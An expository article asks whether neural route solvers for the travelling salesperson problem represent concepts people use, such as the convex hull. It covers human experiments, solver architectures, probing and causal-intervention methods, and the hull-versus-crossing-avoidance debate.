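# Do neural route solvers represent the concepts people use to plan tours?

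## The problem, the people who solve it and the networks trained on it

The travelling salesperson problem (TSP) is to find the shortest tour of a set of points, where a tour is a closed route that visits every point once. Here the points are dots on a plane and distance is straight-line distance. Operations researchers study the problem because delivery firms and manufacturers face versions of it daily. Psychologists took it up in the 1990s because people are surprisingly good at it. Given a few dozen dots, people can draw by eye a tour not much longer than the shortest. Since 2015 computer scientists have also trained neural networks to construct tours, and some now examine what those networks compute as they do so. The psychologists and the computer scientists use many of the same words, such as boundary, cluster and neighbour, but it is an open question whether the words refer to the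 same concepts.

### Tours, hulls and rules of thumb

Checking every tour is feasible only for very small sets of points. From a fixed starting point, the other n − 1 points can be visited in (n − 1)! orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (n − 1)!/2 different tours. Ten points have 181,440 tours, which a computer can check in an instant. Twenty points have about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup>, which would take nearly two years to check at a billion tours a second. Thirty points would take about 140 trillion years at the same rate.

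No known method is guaranteed to find the shortest tour quickly for every large set of points. But exact solvers are often fast in practice because they can rule out many tours at once without listing them. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, ran one such solver, Concorde, on 10,000 random problems of 100 points each. It found all 10,000 shortest tours in three minutes on a 32-processor machine. So at the sizes that matter here, researchers can usually find the shortest tour and calculate any other tour's optimality gap, the percentage by which it is longer than the shortest.

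In a small example, four points are the corners of a rectangle 8 cm wide and 6 cm high, with A at the bottom left, B at the bottom right, C at the top right and D at the top left. A fifth point, E, is 3 cm from the left edge and 4 cm above the bottom. The convex hull is the smallest convex polygon that encloses all the points, the shape a rubber band would take if it snapped tight around them. Here the hull is the rectangle, so A, B, C and D are hull points and E is an interior point.

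Five points allow twelve tours. The shortest runs A, B, C, E, D and back to A, and measures 29.0 cm. The tour A, E, D, C, B measures 30.6 cm, a gap of 5.6 per cent. The tour A, E, C, B, D measures 32.4 cm, a gap of 11.7 per cent. It crosses itself and also breaks hull order, which means it visits the corners in an order, A, C, B, D, that is not their order round the rectangle. A shortest tour never breaks hull order, because a tour that does must cross itself, and undoing a crossing makes a tour shorter.

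The simplest method for building a tour is the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes next to the closest unvisited point. Starting from A, it visits E, D, C and then B, giving the 30.6 cm tour. Starting from B or C, it happens to give the shortest tour. Short early steps leave behind points that take long steps to reach at the end. On random problems of 100 points, Kool and colleagues measured an average gap of 24.7 per cent for this rule.

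An insertion heuristic works differently. It keeps a closed tour throughout and adds one point at a time, at the place where the detour costs least. Putting point i between neighbours j and k costs

$$d_{ji} + d_{ik} - d_{jk},$$

where d is the distance between two points. Start from the rectangle and insert E. The detour costs 1.0 cm between C and D, 2.6 cm between D and A, 3.4 cm between A and B, and 5.8 cm between B and C, so E goes between C and D and the result is the shortest tour. Much depends on which point goes in next. In the same tests at 100 points, inserting points in random order gave a gap of 9.7 per cent. Always taking the point farthest from the tour so far, which tends to sketch the overall outline early, brought the gap down to 7.6 per cent, while always taking the nearest pushed it up to 21.8.

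### What people can do

The results in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) let us compare people with these rules. Forty adults each solved twelve problems, one at each size from 10 to 120 points in steps of ten. They joined dots on a screen with a mouse and had no time limit. They could delete lines, extend the route from both ends, or build separate pieces and connect them later. After each problem, they learned how much longer their tour was than the shortest one.

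The gap levelled off at around 11 per cent once problems had more than 70 points. That is less than half the gap of the nearest-neighbour rule at 100 points, and close to that of random insertion. The true gap may be slightly larger, because Dry and colleagues estimated the shortest tours with an approximate method, and an estimate that is too long makes everyone's gap look smaller. To make sure the problems were typical, they started with a large pool of random problems at each size and kept only those with the most common number of hull points and an average density of possible crossings. The most common number of hull points is six for 10-point problems and only twelve for 100-point problems, so the hull includes a much smaller share of the points in large problems.

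Time is the more revealing measurement. People took about six seconds plus about 1.7 seconds per point, so a 120-point tour would take roughly three and a half minutes. Part of that time was spent moving the mouse. To estimate how much, the experimenters had five other people trace ready-made tours as fast as they could. Subtracting the tracing time left a little over one second per point for deciding.

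The data cannot distinguish growth proportional to n from the slightly steeper n ln n, but they do rule out anything much faster. For total time, a curve in n² is over a billion times less likely than a straight line. For deciding time, it is some 2,400 times less likely than the best curve. An earlier experiment also found a straight line, but with six participants, three of whom were its authors. In a follow-up with 70 new participants, Dry and colleagues found the same pattern as in their first experiment.

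The number of tours grows factorially with n, but people take only a second or two longer for each added point, so they cannot be searching more than a small share of the tours. Something must narrow the options before they start drawing. Dry and colleagues note that psychologists have proposed that people use the hull, clusters of points, and links between near neighbours, and that the visual system can pick up such structure in less than a second. They suggest separating this rapid perception of the whole display from the slower, serial work of linking one point to the next.

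### How a neural route solver builds a tour

A neural route solver is a neural network trained to construct tours. Its designers choose a form of computation with many adjustable numbers, and a training procedure tunes those numbers on random problems. The designers don't write in rules such as "go to the nearest point". The Attention Model (AM) of Kool and colleagues is the one to start with, since later solvers adapt its parts.

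Each point enters the network as two numbers, its coordinates. A linear formula turns these into a list of 128 numbers, called the point's embedding. At this stage the embedding contains only the point's position.

Next come the attention layers, which mix information between points. From each point's embedding the layer computes three shorter lists, a query **q**, a key **k** and a value **v**, by multiplying the embedding with learned matrices. The weight that point i gives to point j depends on how well i's query matches j's key:

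$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where d is the length of the query and key lists. The layer sums the values of all points with these weights and adds the result to i's embedding. It does this eight times in parallel with different matrices, so that a point can draw on different parts of the set in different ways, and then passes each embedding through a small network of its own. After a few such layers an embedding can reflect a point's surroundings as well as its position. It could, for instance, come to encode whether some line through the point has all the other points on one side, which is the mark of a hull point. Nothing in the design forces it to.

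The layers up to here form the encoder. A decoder then builds the tour one point at a time. It combines the average of all the embeddings with the embeddings of the current point and the starting point to form a query. It scores each unvisited point by how well the point's key matches this query, then converts the scores to probabilities. Visited points get a probability of zero. In the usual "greedy" mode, the solver takes the most probable point. That point becomes the current one, and the decoder runs again until no points remain and the route closes. The decoder doesn't use the order of the points already visited, and doesn't need to, because that order doesn't affect which path from the current point through the unvisited ones to the start is short.

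AM's process loosely resembles the division that Dry and colleagues draw in people between first taking in the whole display and then making the links one by one. But AM can only add to the end of its route and cannot undo a step, whereas the people in the experiment could erase lines and start in several places at once.

AM learns from tour length alone. During training the solver produces a tour by sampling from its probabilities, and the procedure compares its length L with a baseline b, the length of the greedy tour that the best earlier version of the network makes on the same points. The adjustment follows the gradient

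$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(L - b)\,\nabla \log p\big],$$

where p is the probability that the network gave to the sampled tour. Descending this gradient makes the choices in shorter-than-baseline tours more probable and those in longer ones less so. Over about 128 million random problems the network never receives an example of a good tour.

### Long encoding against long decoding

*POMO* (Kwon, Choo and colleagues, 2020) keeps AM's network almost unchanged, with six encoder layers instead of three, but trains it differently. One tour can be written as many sequences, since A, B, C, D, E and B, C, D, E, A describe the same loop. AM learns to favour particular starting points although none is better than another. POMO instead builds a tour starting from every point and uses the average length of these tours as the baseline. When Kwon and colleagues trained the same architecture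 both ways, the gap for a single greedy tour at 100 points was 3.5 per cent with AM's method and 1.07 per cent with POMO's. Taking the best tour over all starting points and eight rotated or mirrored copies of the problem reduced POMO's gap to 0.14 per cent.

AM and POMO do nearly all their computing before they start building the tour. The embeddings then stay fixed, and a single light decoder layer uses them at every step. In *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023) suspected that this was why such solvers do badly on problems larger than those in their training. Their solver, LEHD (for "light encoder and heavy decoder"), does most of its computing while building the tour. It runs one encoder layer at the start. At each step, a six-layer decoder then recomputes the embeddings for only the current point, the starting point and the unvisited points.

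LEHD does so much computing per step that training it on tour length is impractical, because that method has to complete whole tours before it can score them. Luo and colleagues instead used Concorde to solve a million random 100-point problems and trained LEHD to reproduce the answers. Any stretch of a shortest tour is itself the shortest path between its two ends through the points in between, so each solved problem yields many exercises, of any length from four points up and in either direction. In each exercise, the network predicts the next point. With the same amount of computing on 50-point problems, LEHD had a gap of 5.4 per cent after training on tour length and 0.4 per cent after training on solved tours.

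| | AM | POMO | LEHD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2019 | 2020 | 2023 |
| Encoder layers, run once | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Decoder layers, run at every step | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Learns from | length of its own tours | length of its own tours | optimal tours |
| Gap at 100 points, one greedy tour | 4.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |

All three beat the people in the experiment by a wide margin at this size, and they take a fraction of a second, compared with about three minutes for a person. At 1,000 points, ten times the training size, LEHD's greedy tours were 3.2 per cent too long, while POMO's were 40.6 per cent too long even with its rotated and mirrored copies.

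Where to look for a network's representation of the layout of the points depends on its architecture. In AM and POMO, the decoder adds little, so whatever the network computes about the layout has to be in the fixed embeddings before the first step. In LEHD, a point's embedding can change in the decoder as the tour proceeds, so the decoder is the part to examine.

LEHD differs from the other two networks in both its training and its layers, so either could explain a contrast between them. Luo and colleagues partly separated these explanations by training POMO on solved tours too. It performed well at 100 points but still failed on large problems, which suggests that LEHD scales because of its heavy decoder. But they measured tour length, so it is still unclear which difference would explain any contrast in what the networks represent.

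### Where the solvers stand in 2026

These are no longer the newest designs. *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (Ba, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 344 methods in the literature up to November 2025, and the best of them do very well on the field's usual test problems, in which points are scattered uniformly at random. On these problems, a solver called GenSCO, which repeatedly disturbs and repairs a complete tour, came within 0.0003 per cent of the leading hand-designed program, LKH-3, at 100 points and within 0.03 per cent at 1,000.

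The same survey then tested solvers on 228 standard benchmark problems of up to 100,000 points, including maps of countries, layouts from chip design and heavily clustered sets. LKH-3 had an average gap of 0.03 per cent. The best neural solver, DRHG, which removes parts of a finished tour and rebuilds them, averaged 1.7 per cent. Among solvers that build a tour once from start to finish, as AM and LEHD do, the best was L2R at 8.1 per cent. Random insertion, which involves no learning, averaged 14.1 per cent. LEHD in greedy mode averaged 16.2 per cent over only the 186 problems it could complete.

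LEHD's poor result came mostly from the larger problems. On benchmark problems with fewer than 1,000 points, still far larger than those the psychologists used, its gap was 4.9 per cent, compared with 10.6 for random insertion and 25.3 for the nearest-neighbour rule. Even so, Ba and colleagues think the general drop in the solvers' performance most likely comes from overfitting to the evenly scattered points they were trained on. If they are right, some of what a solver has learned is specific to evenly scattered points, and a concept found inside it may reflect the training set as much as the TSP.

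### Terms for looking inside a solver

An embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent one point. The 128 numbers can be thought of as a location in a 128-dimensional space. Each layer produces a new embedding of the same point, and LEHD's decoder computes a new series of them at each step.

A feature is a direction in that space. Its value at each point is how far that point's embedding extends along the direction. For example, a feature might have high values for points at the edge of the set and low values for points in the middle.

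A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict a chosen property from the embeddings. It computes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers in each embedding. The experimenter fits the weights on points where the property is known, then tests the probe on new points. If the probe succeeds, the embeddings contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct each embedding accurately by combining only a few features from a large learned set. A probe tests for a property the experimenter chose beforehand, whereas an SAE learns its features first, and a person then names each one by looking at the points where it takes high values.

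An intervention changes an internal value, or a single aspect of the input, to test whether the network's choice changes as predicted. In *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers*, Askari, Teymourian and colleagues (2026) use three kinds of intervention on the solvers described here. They replace an embedding with an average one, swap in the embedding of a different point, or push an embedding along the direction a probe has found. Almost any disturbance will alter the output somewhat, so they compare these pushes with pushes of the same size in random directions.

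## What it takes for a person and a network to share a concept

Saying that a solver "has the concept of a hull point" could mean several things, and evidence for one may not support another. The table lists four claims about a concept X, which could be hull point, cluster, near neighbour or any other. Each claim is stronger than the one before and includes it.

| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
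|---|---|---|
| 1. Resemblance | The solver's tours look like those of a method that uses X | Tours |
| 2. Readability | A simple probe can read X off the solver's embeddings in new problems | A probe that beats suitable controls |
| 3. Tracking | Some internal feature follows X, even where X comes apart from whatever usually accompanies it | Inputs changed so that they come apart |
| 4. Use | That feature affects the choice of the next point in the way X should | Interventions on the feature |

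### Tours that look guided

Suppose a solver's tours always visit the hull points in their order around the hull. Twelve hull points can be visited in 11!/2 different orders, so a random tour would keep hull order only about once in 20 million. The solver therefore seems to need information about where the hull is.

But a procedure can produce a tour that keeps hull order without working out which points are on the hull. It starts with a random tour and repairs crossings one at a time, deleting two lines that cross and reconnecting their ends so that the route is still a single loop. Each repair shortens the tour, so the process must stop, and it stops only when no crossings remain. A tour with no crossings keeps hull order. In the five-point example, the tour A, E, C, B, D needs only one repair, which replaces the lines AE and BD with AB and ED and produces the shortest tour.

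A tour is better evidence of the rule that produced it when rival rules predict different tours. *Vervet monkeys use paths consistent with context‐specific spatial movement heuristics* describes such an experiment with wild monkeys in Uganda. The experimenter arranged six feeding platforms so that, from any starting platform, the shortest route differed from the nearest-neighbour route, and a monkey's path could count against one rule or the other. A path that matches a rule still doesn't prove that the monkey used it, because another rule might produce the same path.

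### Reading the concept off the embeddings

The coordinates of a problem's points determine everything about its layout, including which points are on the hull and even which tour is shortest. A powerful enough probe could work these out from the raw coordinates, so its success would be evidence about the probe rather than the solver. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves all of the input.

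Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can do by itself. Their probes labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on, using the internal representations of a language model called ELMo. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary got a random label, which it kept wherever it occurred. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control is its selectivity.

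A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 per cent on the real labels and 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its selectivity (the difference between the two scores) was only 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real labels but only 71.2 per cent on the random ones, so its success is much better evidence about ELMo. Ranking by selectivity can also reverse a ranking by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

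This method doesn't carry over to route solvers unchanged, because points, unlike words, don't recur from one problem to the next. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them more broadly. One way is to identify another property the probe could be using and shuffle the labels among examples that share it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when experimenters transplant them. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. For a hull probe, one could similarly shuffle the hull labels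 among points at the same distance from the edge of the square. If the real probe did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, its accuracy would reflect only distance from the edge.

A simpler check is to run the same probe on embeddings from before the first attention layer, which contain only each point's own coordinates. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, tried to recover the distance between the current point and an unvisited one. From AM's first embeddings, a linear probe accounted for none of the variation in distance. When they let the probe use products of its inputs as well, it accounted for 71 per cent. The square of a distance expands into products of coordinates, so the more powerful probe could do most of the calculation itself. The same kind of probe accounted for 79 per cent from POMO's last encoder layer, only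 8 percentage points more than from AM's embeddings before any attention layer.

Belinkov reports that some researchers favour the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information a representation contains. For a route solver, the amount of information is less interesting, since the coordinates already determine everything about the layout. The more important question is whether the network has put a property into a form that its later layers could easily use. A linear probe is a reasonable, if rough, test of that.

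### Telling the concept from its companions

Solvers usually train on random problems whose points are scattered evenly over a square, so hull points tend to lie near the square's edges. A probe for hull points could therefore do well by relying on a feature for "near the edge of the square", which is a different concept. A point near the edge can be interior if other points lie farther out, and when all the points are clustered in the middle of the square, the hull points are far from its edges.

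To tell a hull feature from a feature for the edge of the page, an experimenter has to change the input. In the five-point example, the experimenter could move D from the top left corner to a spot 6 cm from the left and 2 cm from the bottom. E would then change from an interior point to a corner of the hull without moving. A hull feature must change its value at E, while a feature for the edge of the page must not.

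A signal that merely correlates with X will also correlate with many other things. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how different sciences think about representation, gives the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Their response carries information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a small piece of texture. Correlation alone gives no reason to say that the cells represent one of these rather than another. Experimenters can rule some of them out by changing the inputs, but only those they thought to test.

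### Information present and information used

Even a feature that follows the hull perfectly may have no effect on the tour. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a tiny network that shows how this can happen. It adds three digits using three internal units, which hold the sum of the first two digits, the sum of all three, and the last digit alone. The output copies the full sum, and the other two units have no effect on it. A probe can still read the sum of the first two digits perfectly, which could wrongly suggest that the network gets its answer by adding the third digit to that sum.

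Geiger and colleagues use a test called an interchange intervention. They run the network on a second input and copy one internal value from that run into the run on the first input. If the second input is 4, 5, 6, its first two digits sum to 9. A network that added in two steps would then output 9 + 3 = 12, but the tiny network still outputs 6.

Trained networks can have the same problem. Belinkov's review describes experiments in which researchers removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations. Removing some properties that probes had read very well made little difference to the model's performance. In other experiments, a probe could learn to predict a property from a network's representations even though the property never varied in the network's training examples and so couldn't help with the task. But in another case, researchers used a probe to adjust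 a language model's representations, which improved its predictions on sentences designed to test whether verbs agree with their subjects. So the model did use some of what the probe could read.

A route solver could easily produce information it doesn't use, as a by-product of other computations. For example, if a layer averages the positions of the points around a given point, the average hints at whether they all lie to one side of it, and so whether it is on the hull.

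Causal abstraction is the general theory behind interchange interventions. It defines when a simple algorithm is a faithful account of a complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the central condition as

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. ω translates that intervention into one on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's resulting state into the algorithm's terms. The condition requires that intervening on the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it. In practice the match is rarely perfect, so *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for such methods, scores the proportion of interchange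 interventions after which the network's output matches the one the algorithm predicts.

For a route solver, the algorithm specifies what "in the way X should" means. Suppose the hypothesis is that a solver keeps hull order by using a feature for hull points. After visiting A and B in the five-point example, the solver can go to C, the next hull point, or to E, an interior point, but not yet to D. In the altered problem, where D is moved inside, E is a hull point that comes after C. If the hypothesis is right, copying the hull feature's value at E from the altered problem into the original should lower the probability of going from B to E, because E would then count as a hull point to be visited after C. E is almost as close to B as C is (6.4 cm against 6.0), so distance alone wouldn't rule it out. Any other change in the probabilities would show that the feature matters but not that it works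 as a hull feature.

Interventions can also mislead, because they may create embeddings that the network never produces by itself, such as one with its hull value from one problem and everything else from another. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point in the disc with the vertical coordinate of another can give a point outside it, as far as r√2 from the centre. The paper reports such departures with three widely used methods of intervention. Some are harmless, because the difference doesn't affect what later layers compute. Others activate pathways that are normally inactive, and these can produce the behaviour that the experimenter predicted. The random pushes that Askari and colleagues use for comparison can't rule out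 a normally inactive pathway that responds specifically to the probe's direction.

The translation can also be too flexible. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under a few mild conditions, any network that performs a task implements any algorithm for that task if arbitrarily complicated translations are allowed. A solver would then implement both a method that uses hulls and one that doesn't, as long as both produced its tours. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept these as implementations in a minimal sense but doubt that they explain much. They think an explanation is worth more if it predicts what the network will do in new cases. For a route solver, this suggests restricting features to simple directions, finding them on evenly scattered points and then testing them on clustered ones.

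### The same levels in people

Most of the evidence about people consists of their tours, so it bears on resemblance. *Planning Your Route* reviews several proposed accounts of these tours, including that people start from the hull, that they plan hierarchically, and that they simply avoid crossing lines. Supporters of the hull and crossing-avoidance accounts have disputed each other's evidence. This dispute is hard to settle from tours alone, as the repaired random tour shows, because any tour without crossings also visits the hull points in their order around the hull. People's tours are also close to the shortest, and such tours tend to look alike however people arrive at them.

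The nearest human equivalent of readability is that people can pick out X quickly enough for it to guide the tour. Timings and verbal reports are both useful evidence of this. If people can perceive an outline in under a second, it is available before they draw the first line. Someone who says "I went round the outside first" can clearly recognise the outside, but may be describing the finished drawing rather than how they drew it.

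Researchers can separate X from the features that usually occur with it by altering the stimuli people see, just as they can by changing a solver's inputs. *Get the unbalance right* summarises earlier work on what happens when the places to visit do or don't stand out from others on a map. If they stand out, people can see a rough overall route and refine it. If they don't, people have to remember the locations, and they simplify the task by dividing it into regions or clusters. The hull could be identical in both cases, so people in the first case must be using an outline they can see rather than the geometric hull. AM and LEHD receive every point as a pair of coordinates, so this difference has no equivalent in them.

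Altering a stimulus can also give some evidence of which features an animal or person uses. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of worms just as they hunted real worms, which suggests that the frogs use only features that worms and cutouts share. Similarly, if moving one dot puts another on the hull, and people then visit that second dot at a different point in the tour, this suggests that they use the hull. But moving a dot also changes distances and possible crossings, so the experimenter has to rule those out as explanations. An unnatural display may also trigger a different mechanism, as Baker and colleagues warn about the frogs.

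To show directly that a person uses a concept, an experimenter would have to intervene in the brain. Researchers have done this for simpler concepts. Electrical stimulation of an area that responds to faces makes people see face-like shapes, and interventions on an area that responds to motion change monkeys' judgements of direction. For a hull point, the experimenter would need to find where the brain registers that a dot is on the outline, and change that response without changing where the dot seems to be. Baker and colleagues point out that stimulation often affects whole regions, which would be far too coarse for this.

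Networks do not pose this difficulty, because researchers can measure and change their internal values exactly, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) emphasise in *Causal Abstraction*. Researchers can even compare two networks directly by feeding internal activity from one into the later layers of the other and checking whether performance survives. Nobody can do that with a person and LEHD. A claim that people and solvers share a concept is only as well supported as the weaker of the two sets of evidence, and when the claim is about use, the evidence about people will usually be weaker.

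### What a concept picks out and what it does

Suppose a person and a solver both track hull points perfectly. Whether they share a concept still depends on what defines a concept. One answer is that a concept is defined by what it picks out. On this view, they share the concept if each has an internal state that goes with hull points and nothing else, even if one state is a pattern of activity in nerve cells and the other is a direction in a 128-dimensional space. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) explains the standard distinction between a representation's vehicle, the physical or computational state, and its content, what that state represents.

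The other answer is that the concept depends on its role in thought and action. Philosophers call the strongest version of this view conceptual role semantics. A person might use the outline as a first sketch of the whole tour, while a solver might use the same information only to avoid leaving remote points until last. Both would track the same points, but on this view they would have different concepts.

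Both answers have problems on their own. "Corner of the smallest enclosing convex polygon" and "point with a line through it that has all the other points on one side" pick out the same points in every possible problem, so no change of input could separate them. Yet the first is more useful for planning, because someone who sees the polygon also sees the order of its corners, while a network that checks each point for such a line finds only which points are on the hull. If the whole role counts, however, sharing becomes almost impossible. AM and LEHD build tours in different ways, so they might share no concepts with each other, let alone with people.

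A workable compromise is to require only the part of the role that the concept's name implies. A hull concept should help keep the outer points in order, and a cluster concept should favour finishing one group before starting another. This is what "in the way X should" means at level 4, and people and solvers can differ in everything else.

Geiger, Harding and Icard add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes that this belongs in the definition, but errors are useful evidence either way. A feature that matches the hull at 97 points out of 100 might represent the hull with occasional errors, or it might represent some other property perfectly. If it represents the hull, then when it wrongly marks an interior point, the solver should treat that point as a hull point, and the tour should be worse in a predictable way. Psychologists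 could look for the same mistake in people by using a display that makes an interior dot appear to lie on the outline.

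## The convex hull and crossing lines in human tours

When people draw a tour by eye, they nearly always visit the hull points in order around the hull. Psychologists agree on this but have argued since the 1990s about why. One explanation is that people see the outline of the dots and use it as a first draft of the tour. Another is that people avoid crossing lines, which produces hull order whether or not they notice the outline.

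### The outline as a first draft

James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod proposed the first explanation, the convex hull hypothesis, in 1996. They assumed that the visual system automatically picks out the boundary of a group of dots, and that people are sensitive to the fact that the shortest tour visits the hull points in their order around that boundary. If so, people can order the hull points with almost no thought and mainly have to decide where the interior points go. A problem should therefore get harder as the number of interior points rises, regardless of the total number of points.

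They tested this in two experiments, one in which 45 people drew tours through 10 points and one in which 20 people drew tours through 20 points. The number of interior points varied from one to six in the new 10-point problems and went up to 16 in the 20-point ones. People drew similar tours when there were few interior points, and their tours differed more as the number rose. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000), in *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, list other regularities in the same data. Of the 455 tours, 449 kept hull order and only 11 had crossing lines. On the 20-point problems, the average gap was 6.3 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the nearest-neighbour rule.

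When the total number of points is fixed, each extra interior point means one fewer hull point, so the design could not separate the effects of the two. Michael Lee and Douglas Vickers argued in 2000 that the result might come from how MacGregor and Ormerod had constructed their problems. MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle replied in *Evaluating the importance of the convex hull* (2000). They reanalysed the data and concluded that the number of interior points and the total number of points might both matter.

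The 2000 model turns the hypothesis into a procedure, using the insertion cost from the first section:

1. Sketch a line between each pair of neighbouring hull points. These lines are a guide and not yet part of the tour.
2. Choose a starting point and a direction at random. If the start is an interior point, go straight to the hull.
3. Consider the line from the current point to the next one, and find the unvisited interior point that would fit into it most cheaply.
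4. If that point would fit more cheaply into a different line, leave it for later and move to the end of the current line. Otherwise insert it, and consider the new line from the current point to the inserted one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the tour is complete.

In the five-point example, suppose the model starts at A and goes anticlockwise. Inserting E between C and D would add less length than inserting it between A and B, so the model goes to B, where it passes over E again. At C, there is no other line where inserting E would add less length, so the model goes to E, then to D and back to A, which is the shortest tour. With several interior points, the tour can depend on the starting point and direction, so the model produces a range of tours for one problem, as a group of people does.

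MacGregor and colleagues compared the model with 103 people on a 48-point problem. The average human and model tour lengths were within one per cent of each other, although the worst human tour was 8 per cent longer than the model's worst. Of the people who marked where they began, 72 per cent had started on the hull, compared with the 29 per cent expected from random choice. The model predicted the lengths of these tours better than the lengths of tours that began inside the hull. It cannot respond to patterns such as regular spacing or close groups of dots, which also affect what people draw.

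### Why a tour without crossings keeps hull order

In 2003 Iris van Rooij, Ulrike Stege and Alissa Schactman argued that hull order was no evidence for the hull hypothesis. Their argument depends on a short proof, which is simplest when no three points lie on one line.

The first step shows that crossings waste length. Suppose a tour goes from p to q and later from r to s, and the lines pq and rs cross at x. Replace them with pr and qs, and travel the stretch between q and r in the opposite direction, so that the route is still a single loop. A straight line is shorter than a detour through x, so

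$$|pr| + |qs| < (|px| + |xr|) + (|qx| + |xs|) = |pq| + |rs|.$$

The repair in the five-point example replaces lines of 5 cm and 10 cm with lines of 8 cm and 3.6 cm, which shortens the tour by 3.4 cm.

The second step shows that a tour that breaks hull order must cross itself. Such a tour must somewhere go from a hull point u to a hull point v that is not next to u on the hull, visiting only interior points in between. This stretch divides the hull in two. Because u and v are not neighbours, each part contains at least one other hull point, so the rest of the tour has to visit both parts. It can't go round the outside, because a straight line between two points of a convex polygon stays inside the polygon. It also can't pass through a point on the stretch, because a tour visits each point only once. So it must cross one of the stretch's lines.

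It follows that every tour without crossings keeps hull order. Of the 455 tours from 1996, 444 had no crossings, so they had to keep it. The other 11 could have kept or broken hull order, and five kept it. Finding that 449 tours kept hull order therefore adds little to finding that 444 had no crossings. The proof also applies to tours produced by a neural route solver.

A tour can visit the points on the convex hull in order and still cross itself among the interior points, so the hull hypothesis doesn't explain why people's tours rarely cross themselves. An aversion to crossings would explain hull order, because a tour without crossings always keeps that order. Van Rooij and colleagues proposed that people avoid crossings because they understand that crossings make a tour longer than necessary. They also noted that some people in the earlier data may have thought the rules forbade crossings,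 since they had drawn curved lines to get around a line that a straight one would have crossed.

### Tours that do cross

Tours with crossings can show whether people follow the hull for some reason other than avoiding crossings. Van Rooij and colleagues pooled 1,826 tours from seven experiments. Of the 117 tours with crossings, 45 (38 per cent) visited the hull points in order around the hull. The researchers concluded that there was no evidence that people tend to follow the hull.

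Whether 38 per cent is low depends on how often people would keep hull order if they ignored the hull. Only one of the (h − 1)!/2 possible orders of h hull points is hull order, so a random order is right with probability

$$\frac{2}{(h-1)!}.$$

This is 1 in 3 for four hull points, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six. Ten random points have 5.95 hull points on average, a figure MacGregor (2017) quotes in *Heuristics for Comparing the Lengths of Completed E-TSP Tours*. Compared with these odds, 38 per cent is very high.

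But a random order is too weak a baseline. Someone who ignores the hull and links nearby dots will often go from one hull point to its neighbour, because the two are close together. A fairer baseline would use tours that cross, are about as short as people's, and come from a method with no information about the hull. Neither Van Rooij and colleagues nor their opponents, in their reply, calculated one.

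The baseline also depends on the number of interior points. With only one, a tour that keeps hull order is the hull with one side bent inwards. Such a tour cannot cross itself, so every tour with a crossing breaks hull order, even if the person was trying to follow the hull. With many interior points, a tour has more ways to cross itself and still keep hull order. In the 1996 data, none of the five crossing tours through 10 points kept hull order, while five of the six through 20 points did. These numbers are tiny, but they show that pooling tours of different sizes could be misleading.

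### The reply of 2004

MacGregor, Chronicle and Ormerod replied in 2004 that avoiding crossings doesn't explain why people's tours are so short. For each of six 10-point problems from 1996, they generated 100 random tours without crossings. The average gap for these tours ranged from 14.6 to 21.4 per cent, compared with 0.8 to 3.8 per cent for people and 0 to 4.8 per cent for the hull model.

There are also theoretical grounds for this doubt. In *Approximation Ineffectiveness of a Tour-Untangling Heuristic*, Manthey and van Rhijn (2023) studied repairing a tour's crossings until none remain. They proved that in the worst case, the ratio of the resulting tour's length to the shortest tour's length grows at least in proportion to the number of points. On random problems, though, the method did far better than their analysis suggested.

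This rules out crossing avoidance as a complete account of human tours, but van Rooij and colleagues had not offered it as one, and had said that both hypotheses could be true. They did not, however, give a procedure by which people could avoid crossings. MacGregor and colleagues pointed out that so few tours are free of crossings that people could hardly find one by trial and error. A line drawn early can also make a crossing unavoidable many steps later.

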